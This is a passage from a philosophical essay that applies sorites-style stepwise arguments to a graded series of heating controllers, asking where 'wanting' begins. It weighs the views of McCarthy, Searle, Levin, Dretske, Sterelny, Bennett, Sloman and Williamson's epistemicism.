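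McCarthy's abstract lists wants alongside beliefs and intentions as qualities that we can sometimes correctly ascribe to a machine, so the thermostat's goal is presumably a simple want. But he admits that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, and says he defends it partly as a provocation. The language is more helpful for a larger system. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the flow of water but could not, because a valve was stuck.

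McCarthy's view is close to the conclusion that everything with feedback wants something, but he has a way to avoid extending that conclusion to timers and rocks. One of his criteria for a good ascription is that we should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for what a thing does. We therefore ascribe none to a stone that does not change or behave. He also does not think that more complicated machines automatically have more beliefs. He notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, but that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. However, he wants his criteria to remain rather vague, so they will probably not settle which machine between controller 0 and the timer is the last to have a goal.

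In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) rejects any such view from the outset. He writes that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledges that he is asserting this without argument, but explains why it matters. If thermostats have beliefs, then mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. McCarthy could reply that his account still separates them, because it lists which mental qualities each machine has and lacks. Searle's objection is more damaging to someone who says only that everything with feedback wants.

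Searle thinks we speak metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives the temperature. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, he argues, so we naturally talk as if the purposes were in the tools. His critics appeal to vagueness, saying that understanding comes in degrees and that sometimes there may be no fact about whether a person understands something. He agrees but considers this irrelevant, since he needs only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he says that a computer's understanding is zero, like his understanding of Chinese, rather than partial, like his understanding of German.

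He supports this with a thought experiment in which he sits in a locked room, matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by following rules written in English. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that no program is sufficient for understanding. He thinks that putting the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from a camera, would add nothing, because he would still be matching shapes he did not understand. Some critics reply that the whole system, with the man, the rules and the paper together, understands Chinese even though the man alone does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand.

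Searle intends this to apply to every mental state that is about something, including desires. He would presumably accept the upward argument's conclusion about the numbered series, since its dials change only the program. The size of the steps would not matter to him, because he thinks a thousand large changes to the program would be just as ineffective. He would not extend the conclusion to people, because he thinks their brains have the right causal powers.

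McCarthy and Searle therefore disagree about the starting point, which no number of small steps can settle. McCarthy already accepts the conclusion of the downward argument, while Searle rejects its starting claim about controller 1,000.

### Levin's continuum

Michael Levin argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) that no bright line separates true cognition from "just physics". His reasons include the smooth series that ancestors, embryos and hybrids form. He argues that for any proposed difference between a creature with true preferences and one without, engineers can now build an in-between form that is impossible to classify as an agent or not.

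This is better evidence for borderline cases than for the absence of a line. An epistemicist would agree that nobody can say whether the in-between form is an agent, but would add that it either is or is not one. Levin's wording leaves some room for this view, since he writes that there is no line for a hybrid to cross but adds in brackets that at least no convincing one has been proposed.

Levin avoids the mistake of inferring sameness from continuity. He accepts that cognitive function differs in major ways between systems, and wants scientists to ask how much cognition a system has, and of what kind. He thinks experiments should decide this by finding which way of treating the system lets us predict and control it best. Nobody knows how to make a pigeon tell dance videos from martial arts videos by controlling its neurons one at a time, but people can simply train it, which is good evidence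 that it is a learner. He also says that the degree of cognition is not really a single number. If so, we may not be able to rank all machines by how close they are to wanting, even though the engineer can number them.

He and Robert Chis-Ciure, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, do propose a number for one part of cognition, which they call search efficiency. Suppose that an organism is looking for some state, such as a place with more food. Their measure compares the cost of getting there by a random walk with the cost to the organism:

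- search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of random walk ÷ cost to organism)

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does a hundred times better scores 2. In models of amoebas following chemical signals and flatworms regrowing their heads, the organisms do between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times better than chance, so they score from about 2.3 to 21. These scores make a difference of degree precise. But they measure intelligence, not wanting, and there is no obvious score at which a thing starts to want something.

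In his best-known challenge to believers in sharp transitions, Levin asks what "atomic" change in the body, one that cannot be divided further, produces the shift to consciousness. We can ask the same question about wanting. If someone believes that wanting begins with a jump at controller 350 in the numbered series, we can insert another controller between 349 and 350, with a learning rate halfway between theirs. We can keep subdividing in this way until the computer's rounding stops us.

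The challenge is strong against the view that wanting appears in a burst at controller 350. It is much weaker against a sharp boundary with no burst, because a boundary on a continuous scale does not require an indivisible change. For example, learning rates divide exactly into those above 0.15 and those at or below it, even though we can subdivide learning rates as finely as we like.

Levin treats continuity as the null hypothesis and allows that it may turn out to be wrong. He suggests that a patient with a future brain–computer interface might undergo a truly sharp change in consciousness and convince other people of it. But he also says that his framework is "definitely incompatible" with views that cut consciousness off at a sharp line. These statements are consistent if consciousness can jump from one level to a higher one, but not from none to some.

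Levin's later statements are at least as firm. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* (2025), Fridman asks him about the line between things without minds and things with them, and Levin answers that he does not believe in one. Whenever people propose such a line, he says, he can look more closely and find steps in between. He compares it to the word "adult". Nothing special happens on a person's eighteenth birthday, and car rental companies, which look at accident statistics, put the age nearer 25. He accepts that a baby differs from an adult and that some innovations allow abilities to grow dramatically, but he thinks it more useful to study how that growth works than to look for a line. When Fridman objects that conversation needs categories, Levin agrees that they are useful, so long as people remember what they are glossing over.

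In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin says that anyone who wants sharp categories has to argue for them, because development and evolution make a continuum the baseline assumption. This rule is reasonable for bodies, which we know change gradually, but it is less clear that it applies to whether the word "wants" has a boundary. The rule also depends on how closely scientists have looked. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* discusses a similar objection to gradualism about life, which is that we know of so few cases between the clearly living and the clearly non-living that there could be an undiscovered threshold in the gaps. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* notes that some researchers already propose a few large jumps, though the grounds for accepting any particular one are unclear.

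Of the four conclusions, Levin comes closest to holding that the difference is one of degree. But he finds minimal goals even in simple feedback circuits, so he also accepts something like the claim that everything with feedback wants, which lets him avoid the upward argument. A similar puzzle arises when we ask whether a controller wants things enough for us to care what it wants. A thermostat presumably does not and a person does, but no single step between them seems to make the difference.

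### Free will and small steps

Amaya's main subject is the phrase "is free", as philosophers apply it to decisions. He argues in two stages that it is vague. First, the conditions that make a decision free come in degrees. On one popular theory, a free agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, and people can do so in more or fewer possible situations. Second, there is no principled place to put the threshold. Some conditions have a precise scale, but no point on it looks significant. For example, if a free choice must not have been certain in advance, it is unclear how uncertain it had to be. Other conditions, such as responding to moral reasons and not just prudential ones, mark a significant distinction but have no precise scale.

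This also applies to the controllers. The dials have exact settings, but nothing about a learning rate of 0.1 suggests that wanting begins there. Descriptions such as "it learns from its mistakes" and "it acts to get what it values" don't specify how much learning is enough for wanting, though they sound like significant distinctions.

Amaya then applies his view to a well-known argument by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In each of four cases, a man called Plum decides to kill somebody:

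- Scientists manipulate Plum's brain at the time of the decision.
- Scientists manipulated his brain long before it.
- The training practices of his community led him to the decision.
- The decision results from an ordinary history in which earlier events determine everything.

Plum does not seem free in the case where scientists are controlling him at the time. Pereboom finds no significant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not free in the ordinary history either. Michael McKenna recommends starting with the ordinary history, where many philosophers would say that Plum is free, and moving the other way to the conclusion that he is free even under manipulation. Amaya thinks that both arguments fail for the same reason. If the boundary of "free" is vague, then moving from one case to a similar one need not preserve truth. He says that discussing which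 starting attitude is right would be a distraction.

Pereboom denies that he is relying on vagueness. In his view, nothing that changes from case to case could affect moral responsibility. Amaya replies that this begs the question, because the degree of outside influence does change. They disagree about why the steps seem harmless. A step can seem harmless because what changes is irrelevant, as in the row of thermostats arranged by price, and then the stepwise argument is good. It can also seem harmless because the change, though relevant, is too small to notice, and such changes can add up.

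We can often tell these cases apart by looking at the whole range instead of a single step. Raising a thermostat's price from its lowest to its highest value does not change the thermostat, but turning the dial for present worth from 0 to 1 changes a machine that heats an empty house out of habit into one that stops at once. Most accounts of wanting treat that change as relevant, so defenders of the upward argument about controllers cannot easily use Pereboom's reply.

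The comparison has limits. Pereboom's argument has only four cases, so his critics can look for an important difference between two of them, although McKenna points out that Pereboom could always add intermediate cases. The numbered series has a thousand steps, which leaves much less room for that criticism. "Free will" is a term of art, and Amaya confines his thesis to the philosophers' use of it, whereas "wants" is an ordinary word that people use of dogs, babies and sometimes thermostats. Amaya's diagnosis does not show that Plum is free, only that the small steps fail to show that he is not. Likewise, a fault in the upward argument is no evidence that controller 1,000 wants anything. If Searle is right that programs never produce mental states, changing the dials is as irrelevant as changing the price, and the argument about this series is sound.

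## Checking whether any single step makes the difference

The upward argument's general premise covers every n, so one bad step among the thousand in the numbered series is enough to stop the argument. A bad step can be physically tiny. In a company with 1,000 equal shares, the other shareholders can block someone who owns 500, but someone who owns 501 decides every vote. Nobody finds this paradoxical, because control of the company depends on having a majority, and the 501st share supplies it.

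We should therefore check whether a step introduces a feature on which wanting depends or only changes the amount of that feature, rather than how large the step is. Buying the 501st share creates a majority, while buying the 502nd only makes it larger. Some steps do neither, like a small increase in a thermostat's price. A step that introduces the feature is not small in the relevant sense, but the step premise remains appealing when only the amount changes.

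The test needs an account of what wanting depends on. Because the accounts disagree, its results are conditional, such as "if wanting depends on learning, this step matters". Controllers 200 and 201 are the natural pair to test, because controller 200 never gives up on a blocked burner and controller 201 eventually does. Levin demands a change that cannot be divided further. The change from no learning to some learning meets this demand, because an engineer can halve controller 201's learning rate of 0.001 as often as she likes and it will still be above zero.

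### Why the steps seem harmless

People find step premises plausible for quite different reasons, and Wright (1987), in *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox*, argues that it is essential to keep them apart. He describes five:

- If people learn and use a word without instruments or notes, it cannot require distinctions too fine to remember.
- Words such as "bald" and "heap" are useful because people can apply them after a casual look, so they cannot depend on differences that a casual look would miss.
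- A word with moral or social weight, such as "adult", cannot depend on a difference too slight to carry that weight.
- If people can teach a word by pointing to examples, it cannot depend on a difference that nobody can show by pointing.
- If treating a difference as decisive would show that a speaker had misunderstood the word, the difference is not decisive.

A single paradox usually relies on several of these. Wright thinks the paradox about "red" can use all of them except moral or social weight.

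Most of the reasons apply to controllers 350 and 351, whose learning rates are 0.150 and 0.151. Nobody could remember such a small difference, notice it in passing or teach a child the word "want" by pointing to it. Someone who insisted that wanting starts at 0.151 would seem not to understand the word.

The reasons apply less well to controllers 200 and 201. The two machines behave alike for nearly two years even with a blocked burner, so the point about a casual look still holds. But the difference between learning from results and never learning is easy to remember. And someone who says that controller 201 is the first to want anything need not have misunderstood English, because she may believe, as Schroeder does, that desire depends on learning. So the step premise has less support here than at later steps, although it makes the same claim about each.

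Wright thinks the five reasons prove a step premise only if speakers have absorbed a definite set of rules for their language and we can work out those rules from facts about memory, eyesight, teaching and the purposes of words. If both assumptions hold, the rules for some ordinary words contradict each other, which is roughly what the philosopher Michael Dummett concluded. Wright instead blames the assumptions, though by 1987 he applied this diagnosis only to a limited class of words.

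He compares finding the rules to writing down the rules of a game that everyone has played since childhood. If only one player lists a certain rule, the others may still accept it, provided they would all find a breach of it unacceptable. But they would have good reason to drop it if it relied on distinctions too subtle for anyone to have picked up by playing. "Nothing wants anything unless it learns" does badly on this test. People who don't know whether moths learn still say that a moth wants to get to the lamp, and nobody objects. If wanting does depend on learning, that is more likely to be a discovery about wanting than a rule that speakers already follow.

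### Searching for a line and not finding one

Someone who goes through the controllers one at a time may never find a pair where she can say that the first wants nothing and the second wants something. This doesn't show that no such pair exists. Baumgaertner argues in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* that she would probably fail to find one even if there were one.

Baumgaertner imagines a system that sorts people by age. For "middle-aged" it stores three examples, 40, 47 and 50, and accepts anyone up to five years outside their range, so from 35 to 55. When it accepts a 53-year-old, it adds 53 to its examples and from then on accepts ages up to 58. Such a system copes better with a changing world than one that doesn't store new cases, which is part of his reason for thinking that people are like it. But testing cases to find the boundary can move it.

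A judge of controllers could have the same trouble. Say she remembers controllers 850, 900 and 950 as wanters, and accepts as a wanter any controller up to 100 places below the lowest one she remembers. Her boundary is sharp at this moment, because she would accept controller 750 and reject controller 749. But to find the boundary she has to compare those two. When she considers 750, she accepts and remembers it, which moves her limit to 650, so she accepts 749 too.

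With nothing to stop her, this judge would continue down to controller 0. Baumgaertner prevents a category from growing without limit by adding a competing one, such as "elderly", which takes back cases as it expands. For the controllers, the competing category would be a list of machines that want nothing, and her answer about controller 500 might then depend on which end she started from.

This makes a failed search for a sharp boundary only weak evidence against one, though it doesn't show that a boundary exists, and Baumgaertner does not claim otherwise. Suppose a search would certainly fail if there were no boundary and would fail 95% of the time if there were one. Someone who started out 50% confident that there is no boundary should then be only about 51% confident after a failed search.

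His model concerns sorting by resemblance to remembered examples. Someone who opens the machines and reads their learning rates is in a different position, because zero stays in the same place when they think about controller 201. A line based on an account of wanting would therefore be easier to find than one based on our sorting habits, and philosophers have proposed several of the first kind.

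### Learning from results

Fred Dretske held that learning makes the difference. On his account, an internal state that registers how things are must also control movement because of what the creature learned from the results of earlier behaviour. A thermostat's sensor controls the furnace only because somebody connected them, so it does not meet this condition.

A related theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder makes the line easier to locate in the series. As Pober describes it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), the brain's reward system constantly compares expected reward with received reward and uses the difference to update its expectations. To desire something is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is by definition something that triggers this kind of learning. Pober would identify desires with the expected reward instead of the received one.

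The controllers contain all of these quantities. The score V is the expected reward, the points r are the received reward, and r − V is the difference. Controllers 200 and 201 both calculate this difference, but controller 200 multiplies it by 0. Its points therefore trigger no learning, so they are not rewards in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense. On their theory, the step from controller 200 to controller 201 adds the feature that desire depends on. Pober's revision would presumably draw the line at the same step, because controller 200 has no working learning system for its expectations to belong to.

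A defender of the stepwise argument can reply by asking how much learning is needed. A new series could be made of copies of controller 201 with learning rates that shrink towards zero, until the heater would wear out long before it gave up on a blocked burner. If any learning is enough, even the slowest learner in this series wants something, while an otherwise identical heater with a learning rate of zero does not. If a reasonable amount is needed, nobody can say what the smallest reasonable amount is, and the sorites argument starts again at controller 201.

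The reply succeeds against the version that requires a reasonable amount of learning. It does not refute the version on which any learning is enough, since that version has a sharp line and a reason for it. But the new series shows that defenders of this second version must accept that a machine could have a desire that never affected its behavior.

Taken literally, Dretske's condition also depends on a controller's history, which the dial settings do not determine. A new controller 400 has a high learning rate, but it lights the gas heater because the factory set the score at 10. If the burner always works and somebody is always at home, it receives the expected 10 points every evening, so its score never changes. On that reading, this machine does not meet the condition, but an identical machine could meet it if its burner had once been blocked and it now used the electric heater as a result.

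For controller 201, the change would come during the life of one machine. After 692 failures its score for gas is 5.004, and it tries the gas heater again, as it would have done if it had learned nothing. After the 693rd failure the score is 4.999, and it turns to the electric heater, which scores 5. From then on, learning explains what it does. This is a sharp line with a principled basis, much like the tug of the ear that finally makes someone angry. But it is harder to believe that the 693rd failure gave the machine its first desire than that it made the machine switch heaters.

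### A goal separate from any one response

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, looks for the difference in how a creature represents its goals. Spurrett explains and criticises his account in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015). Sterelny starts from what he calls detection systems, in which one cue triggers one response, as when a cockroach feels a gust of air and runs. More elaborate creatures combine several cues and can respond in several ways. They can then have internal states that track the world without being tied to any particular behaviour.

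Sterelny reserves the word "preference" for motivation that uses a representation of a goal and lets the creature work out how to reach it. He seems to accept the psychologist Tony Dickinson's distinction between creatures of habit and "intentional" agents, which are sensitive to what their actions cause and to how much the results are worth.

Psychologists test for this distinction by lowering the value of a food. After a rat learns to press a lever for sugar, the experimenters let it eat sugar away from the lever and then make it ill. They then return it to the lever but supply no sugar, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. If the rat now presses less, it must have connected the lever with sugar and sugar with its lower value. If it presses as often as before, it is acting from habit.

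Neither controller 200 nor controller 201 would pass a test like this. When the family goes on holiday, controller 200 keeps heating the house indefinitely, and controller 201 stops only after a long run of evenings without points. So if wanting requires a goal of Sterelny's kind, the arrival of learning is no more relevant than an increase in price. In that case the step from 200 to 201 is not a counterexample to the step premise, though it may be one on Dretske's criterion. The relevant changes come between controllers 601 and 800, where the present worth of a warm house gradually gains influence.

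Here too, the question "how much?" leads to a new series. Controller 740 heats the empty house and controller 741 does not, but the change comes there only because the factory gave 3 points to leaving both heaters off. With 6 points, it would have come at controller 681. Animal experiments have the same limitation, since whether a rat stops pressing presumably also depends on how ill the food made it and how stiff the lever is. Passing the test shows that the present value of the outcome had enough influence to change that particular choice, but not that the creature belongs to a separate kind.

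One could say instead that any influence is enough, which puts the line between controllers 600 and 601. In controller 601, the worth of a warm room falls from 10 to 9.95 when the family leaves. This can tip a nearly tied choice, but the effect never accumulates as learning does, so this line is harder to take seriously than the one at controller 201. Counting responses gives another sharp line, because a goal that is separate from any one response must be able to guide at least two, and there is no whole number between one and two. But an engineer could build a machine that considers its second response on only one night in ten thousand, so a machine could cross this line with almost no change in how it works.

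The stepwise argument therefore holds up better under this criterion than under Dretske's. The criterion also has trouble with creatures that clearly want things. Sterelny contrasts preferences with drives such as thirst, which signal that the body is leaving its normal state. He asks what could be gained by acting on preferences about drinks instead of sensations of thirst, and he thinks much human behaviour depends on drives and other quick procedures. If only preferences in his sense counted as wanting, a thirsty man who reaches for a glass might not count as wanting water.

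Sterelny can accept this more easily than most people, because he doubts that the preferences we ascribe to one another correspond even roughly to states inside us. He argues that the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so simple internal signals can be trusted. Spurrett thinks Sterelny gives up on internal preferences too soon. He replies that there are limits to how clear such signals can be, and that any creature flexible enough to have something like beliefs could also gain by keeping track of what different outcomes are worth. If he is right, goal representations are probably more widespread than Sterelny supposes, but we would still not know how separate from behaviour a goal has to be.

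### Behaviour that no single trigger covers

Bennett illustrates his condition with an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The animal may get plenty of food this way, but a rule connecting one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement covers everything it does, so Bennett sees no justification for saying that it wants food. His condition is met only if the situations in which an animal acts have nothing simpler in common than their connection with getting food, and the same is true of its movements.

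For this condition, the simpler explanation has to be a trigger, with one kind of input and one kind of output. If any single mechanism could count, the condition would be useless, because one program covers everything that controller 1,000 does.

Controller 200 has such a trigger, which lights the gas heater when the controller's record of the temperature falls below 64°F. This counts against the controller because, given the trigger, there is nothing left to unify by saying that it wants something. Its continued use of a blocked burner does not count against it, because Bennett allows for error. An animal can be trying to get food in a situation that merely resembles one where its movement would work, and a room with a blocked burner closely resembles a room with a working one.

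Controller 201 is slightly different even when it leaves the factory, because Bennett counts how a creature would behave in possible situations as well as actual ones, and in some of these the controller lights the electric heater. We could group its two kinds of movement together by saying that it uses whichever heater has been warming the room. But two triggers would describe what it does nearly as well, one for when the score for gas is at least 5 and another for when it is lower.

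Someone could reply by lining up machines that need two triggers, three triggers and so on, up to machines whose triggers nobody could list, and arguing that one more trigger never turns an unjustified ascription of wants into a justified one. This defeats any attempt to get a sharp upper threshold from Bennett's condition, but he does not hope for one, since he says that the justification is a matter of degree. It does not defeat his exclusion of the thermostat, because when a single trigger covers everything, ascribing wants unifies nothing, rather than unifying a little.

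Bennett's lower boundary is itself vague, however, because the number of triggers depends on how finely we sort the inputs. "Below 64°F" is one kind of input if we group all low readings together and many kinds if we do not. His examples of a single kind, which include a particular smell and a particular sort of patch in the visual field, are also imprecise.

### Lines that only keep thermostats out

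Defenders of the stepwise argument may complain that all these conditions are thresholds people added because they disliked finding that an account of wanting applies to thermostats. The complaint is fair against a rule that a machine needs a learning rate of at least 0.05 to want anything. That rule would make controller 250 the first to want something, and there seems to be no reason to choose 0.05 except to draw the line somewhere.

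We can test whether the complaint is fair in other cases by asking whether anyone would have proposed the condition if thermostats had never existed. The learning condition passes this test, because an example about a human being also motivates it. Pober recalls the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who tends to turn on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and he does not seem to desire to turn radios on. This is a problem for accounts that equate desire with a disposition to act. The reward theory avoids this problem, because a disposition alone need not involve treating anything as a reward. Pober admits that a modified Radioman, whose reward system responded only to turning on radios, might be a problem for the theory.

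Arpaly and Schroeder also have a more general reason for their line. They look for whatever in the brain does what we associate with desire, such as moving people to act. If it forms a single kind that helps scientists explain and predict behaviour, they identify desire with it. Wright's five reasons have little force against such a line, because nobody expects a scientific distinction to be visible at a glance. But the method could fail if wanting turned out to be two different things, as jade turned out to be two different minerals. Those who follow the method most strictly would then drop the word from their science. Even if wanting is a single useful kind, that kind may have vague edges.

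Sterelny's condition also passes, since it comes from a theory about why animals evolved flexible control, and the relevant experiments use rats. Bennett's is the most open to the complaint, because he recommends it to Dennett partly as a way to avoid "skidding down to where the thermostats are". But he reaches it by asking why we should ever explain behaviour by wants when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. He answers that explanations by wants reveal a unity that chemical ones miss. This answer excludes the animal with the tentacles as well as the thermostat, and he says it has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts.

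Agreeing with what most people believe about thermostats is not a flaw in an account, since most of us are more certain that a thermostat wants nothing than we are of any theory of desire. The complaint is damaging only if a condition has no other support. But independent support does not settle the matter, because conditions that have it differ on where wanting begins.

### Many lines instead of one

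In a 1984 paper quoted by Mind Matters (2022), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman argues that we must give up the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without them. He thinks there are many discontinuities among possible systems, and that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He therefore agrees with Levin that there is no single line, but disagrees that the differences are smooth.

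Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, gives an example of what the discontinuities might be. He and his colleagues divide the mind's processing into three layers. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggers. Deliberative mechanisms consider possible futures and make plans. A reflective layer monitors, evaluates and partly redirects the other two. Some animals may have only the reactive layer, and others only the reactive and deliberative layers.

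Each layer makes different mental states possible. Some kinds of fear need only the reactive layer. Apprehension needs the deliberative layer, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Grief and infatuation need the reflective layer, since they involve losing some control of one's thoughts. Sloman concludes that an insect without a deliberative layer cannot be apprehensive, just as it makes no sense to ask how a computer protects its files if it has no file manager.

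He thinks that many everyday words for mental states refer to ill-defined clusters of abilities, with no definite subset that is necessary or sufficient. We can make such a word precise in different ways for different purposes, and he calls it pointless to ask which definition is correct. He thinks debates about whether newborn babies feel pain make no progress because people disagree about what would count as evidence. He would replace the question with several narrower ones, each about a kind of pain that requires a particular architecture.

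For wanting, this approach replaces one question with several. Controller 201 is the first that learns from results, controller 401 is the first whose predictions affect its choices, and controller 601 is the first that takes account of what an outcome is currently worth. None of the 1,001 machines has a reflective layer, so if any kind of wanting requires one, such as wanting to be less impatient, none of them has it.

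The engineer's dials phase in each ability by tiny amounts, but this need not be a problem for Sloman, because he counts internal processes even when they have no effect on outward behaviour. If the planner in controller 0 actually runs, and the machine then multiplies its results by zero, Sloman would presumably say that controller 0 already deliberates. For him, the series would then contain no step from a bare thermostat to deliberation, only changes in how much influence deliberation has.

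A series that suited him would remove the machinery itself. The engineer could start with a planner that compares ten possible actions, then build one that compares nine, and continue down to one that considers a single action and so compares nothing. The step from one action to two is the smallest possible, but it introduces comparison, just as the 501st share creates a majority. She could still make the change more gradual by building planners that consider a second action less and less often, so whether there is a discontinuity depends on which features of the machine we vary.

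Sloman's approach works well for a scientist, who can choose a precise question and answer it, but it is less helpful to someone who has to say in ordinary words whether controller 500 wants to keep the house warm. Controller 500 learns from results, so the reward theory implies that it does. Its predictions affect its choices, but it goes on heating an empty house out of habit, so Sterelny's condition implies that it has no such preference. Each condition has some merit, and the ordinary meaning of "wants" does not determine which to use.

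## Epistemicism: a sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists reject the step premise. They hold that the series contains a last controller that wants nothing, that the next one wants something, and that nobody can find out which two these are. The Stoic Chrysippus took this view of vague words in the third century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its best-known modern defender is Timothy Williamson, author of *Vagueness* (1994).

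### One false premise

Suppose that wanting begins at controller 501. The step premise combines a thousand claims of the form "if controller n wants nothing, neither does controller n + 1", and 999 of them are true. When n is below 500, neither machine wants anything. When n is above 500, controller n does want something, so the "if" part is false, and classical logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. The one false claim, about controllers 500 and 501, makes the step premise false. The downward argument fails at the same pair.

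Epistemicism requires no change to logic. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, treats vagueness as purely a matter of what people can know, so every statement about a controller is still either true or false, a principle called bivalence. He also argues that bivalence cannot fail, and Wright (1994) sets out and criticises that argument in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Let P be the sentence "controller 500 wants something".

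- "P" is true if and only if P, and "not P" is true if and only if not P.
- Suppose that controller 500 is a borderline case, and that this means neither "P" nor "not P" is true.
- "P" is not true, so not P.
- "Not P" is not true, so not not P.
- The last two lines contradict each other.

Wright thinks that a believer in such gaps can resist the argument. If P has no truth value, then the claim that P is true is false, because P has some other status. The opening principle guarantees only that whenever P is true, so is the claim that it is true, and vice versa. That is too weak to justify inferring "not P" from "'P' is not true".

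Wright also thinks the argument starts from a mistaken picture of borderline cases, on which neither verdict is true. Competent judges may disagree about such cases, but on that picture both would be wrong. He prefers to say the matter is still open, which is compatible with either verdict. If two engineers disagree about whether controller 500 wants anything, he can allow that neither has made a mistake. An epistemicist has to say that one of them is wrong, though she can add that the error is blameless because no amount of care would have prevented it.

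Wright also discusses an argument by Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, which can be adapted to the controllers. A jump of 1,000 places can take us from a machine that wants nothing to one that wants something. If a jump of k places can do this, surely a jump of k − 1 places can too. So a jump of one place can. Anyone who rejects the second claim seems to believe in an exact smallest jump that matters, which is another kind of sharp boundary. Wright replies that this refutes only the combination of tolerance, the claim that tiny steps never matter, with clear cases at both ends. Someone can deny that "wants" has a sharp boundary without accepting tolerance, provided she has some other reason to reject the step premise.

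So neither argument forces anyone to accept a sharp line. The stronger argument for epistemicism is that it resolves the paradox without changing anything else, as long as it can explain why the line is so hard to find.

### Margins for error

Williamson compares our knowledge of a vague word with a spectator's knowledge of how many people are in a crowded stadium. She can see that there are more than a thousand. But if she guesses 30,000 and happens to be exactly right, she does not know it, because she would have made the same guess with 29,990 people there. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) gives the general principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning it could not easily have been false. The margin for error is how far a belief must stay from the boundary to be safe.

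The controllers differ from the crowd in that an engineer can read all six dials exactly, so she is not uncertain about the machine. Williamson traces the source of error to the word. People could easily have used "bald" very slightly differently, so that it expressed a slightly more demanding property, which he calls being bald*, and nobody would have noticed the difference. A person who calls a borderline man bald may be right, but if the word had meant bald*, she would have said the same words about the same scalp and been wrong.

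Suppose, then, that wanting begins at controller 501 and that the margin is 300. Slight differences in use could easily have put the line anywhere from 201 to 801. (These are made-up figures, for illustration only.) Someone who says that controller 600 wants something is right, but only by luck, because the line could easily have been at 650. Someone who says it of controller 900 would have been right wherever in that range the line fell. So

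- a person can know that controller n wants something only if n is at least 501 + 300 = 801
- a person can know that controller n wants nothing only if n is at most 500 − 300 = 200.

| Controllers | Do they want anything? | Can anyone know? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | No | Yes |
| 201 to 500 | No | No |
| 501 to 800 | Yes | No |
| 801 to 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The machines with knowable answers are the stipulated clear cases, except that controller 800, which the series counts as clear, misses by one place.

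The margin also provides a harmless substitute for the step premise: if somebody knows that controller n wants nothing, then controller n + 1 wants nothing. This is true throughout the series, but nobody can use it to reach controller 1,000, because applying it again requires knowing that controller n + 1 wants nothing, and that knowledge runs out at controller 200. An epistemicist might suggest that people accept the step premise because they confuse it with this one. Graff complains that Williamson himself leaves the step premise's appeal unexplained. People not only don't know where the line is but also believe of each particular place that the line is not there, whereas someone who has lost track of a card in a deck does not believe of each position that the card is somewhere else.

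A margin as wide as 300 causes another problem. If the line had been at 801 with the same margin, nobody could have known even that controller 1,000 wants something, because only controllers from 1,101 upwards would have been far enough from the line. The line could easily have been at 801. So although people know that controller 1,000 wants something, they cannot know that they know it. The same reasoning applies to their knowledge that controller 0 wants nothing. An epistemicist could accept this, or deny that the margin is the same wherever the line falls.

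It is also strange that a difference in use too slight to notice could move the line by 300 places. If the line were at 201, a machine that needs nearly two years to give up on a blocked burner would want something, and if it were at 801, a machine that stops heating the house as soon as the family leaves would want nothing. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* also objects that Williamson has nothing plausible to say about our ignorance throughout a borderline area. Small shifts in meaning could explain why we cannot choose between controllers 500 and 501, but it is less clear how they explain our doubts about 250 or 750.

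A sharp line could exist even if Williamson's explanation of why we cannot find it fails. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that vague words have sharp cut-offs, but find his appeal to safety unsatisfactory. Sorensen also accepts sharp cut-offs, but explains our ignorance of them by truth-maker gaps, where a truth-maker is whatever in the world makes a statement true. On this approach, "controller 501 wants something" could be true without anything making it true, so an investigator would have nothing to find. Williamson criticises this approach in *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007) and argues that Sorensen has misidentified the margins he relies on.

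### What could put the line at 501?

Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a word's meaning cannot differ unless its use does. Use includes both what speakers say and how they are disposed to apply the word. Williamson does not claim to know the rule that leads from use to a boundary. Nobody could survey all the relevant dispositions, because there are infinitely many. The encyclopedia adds that the rule seems unknowable, since we could recognise the right one only by checking that it gives the right boundaries. Williamson replies that no theorist of meaning can state such a rule, so it is unfair to demand one from epistemicists alone.

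A sharper objection is that use seems unable to settle the matter when speakers are no more willing to say that controller 500 wants something than to say that it doesn't. Williamson answers that truth and falsehood are not on a par, because a statement is false whenever it fails to be true. When use is evenly balanced, "controller 500 wants something" is therefore false. This would tend to push the line up to where use begins to favour "wants". But if somebody coined the word "inert" for things without wants, and people were equally undecided about applying it to controller 500, the same rule would make the controller neither a wanter nor inert.

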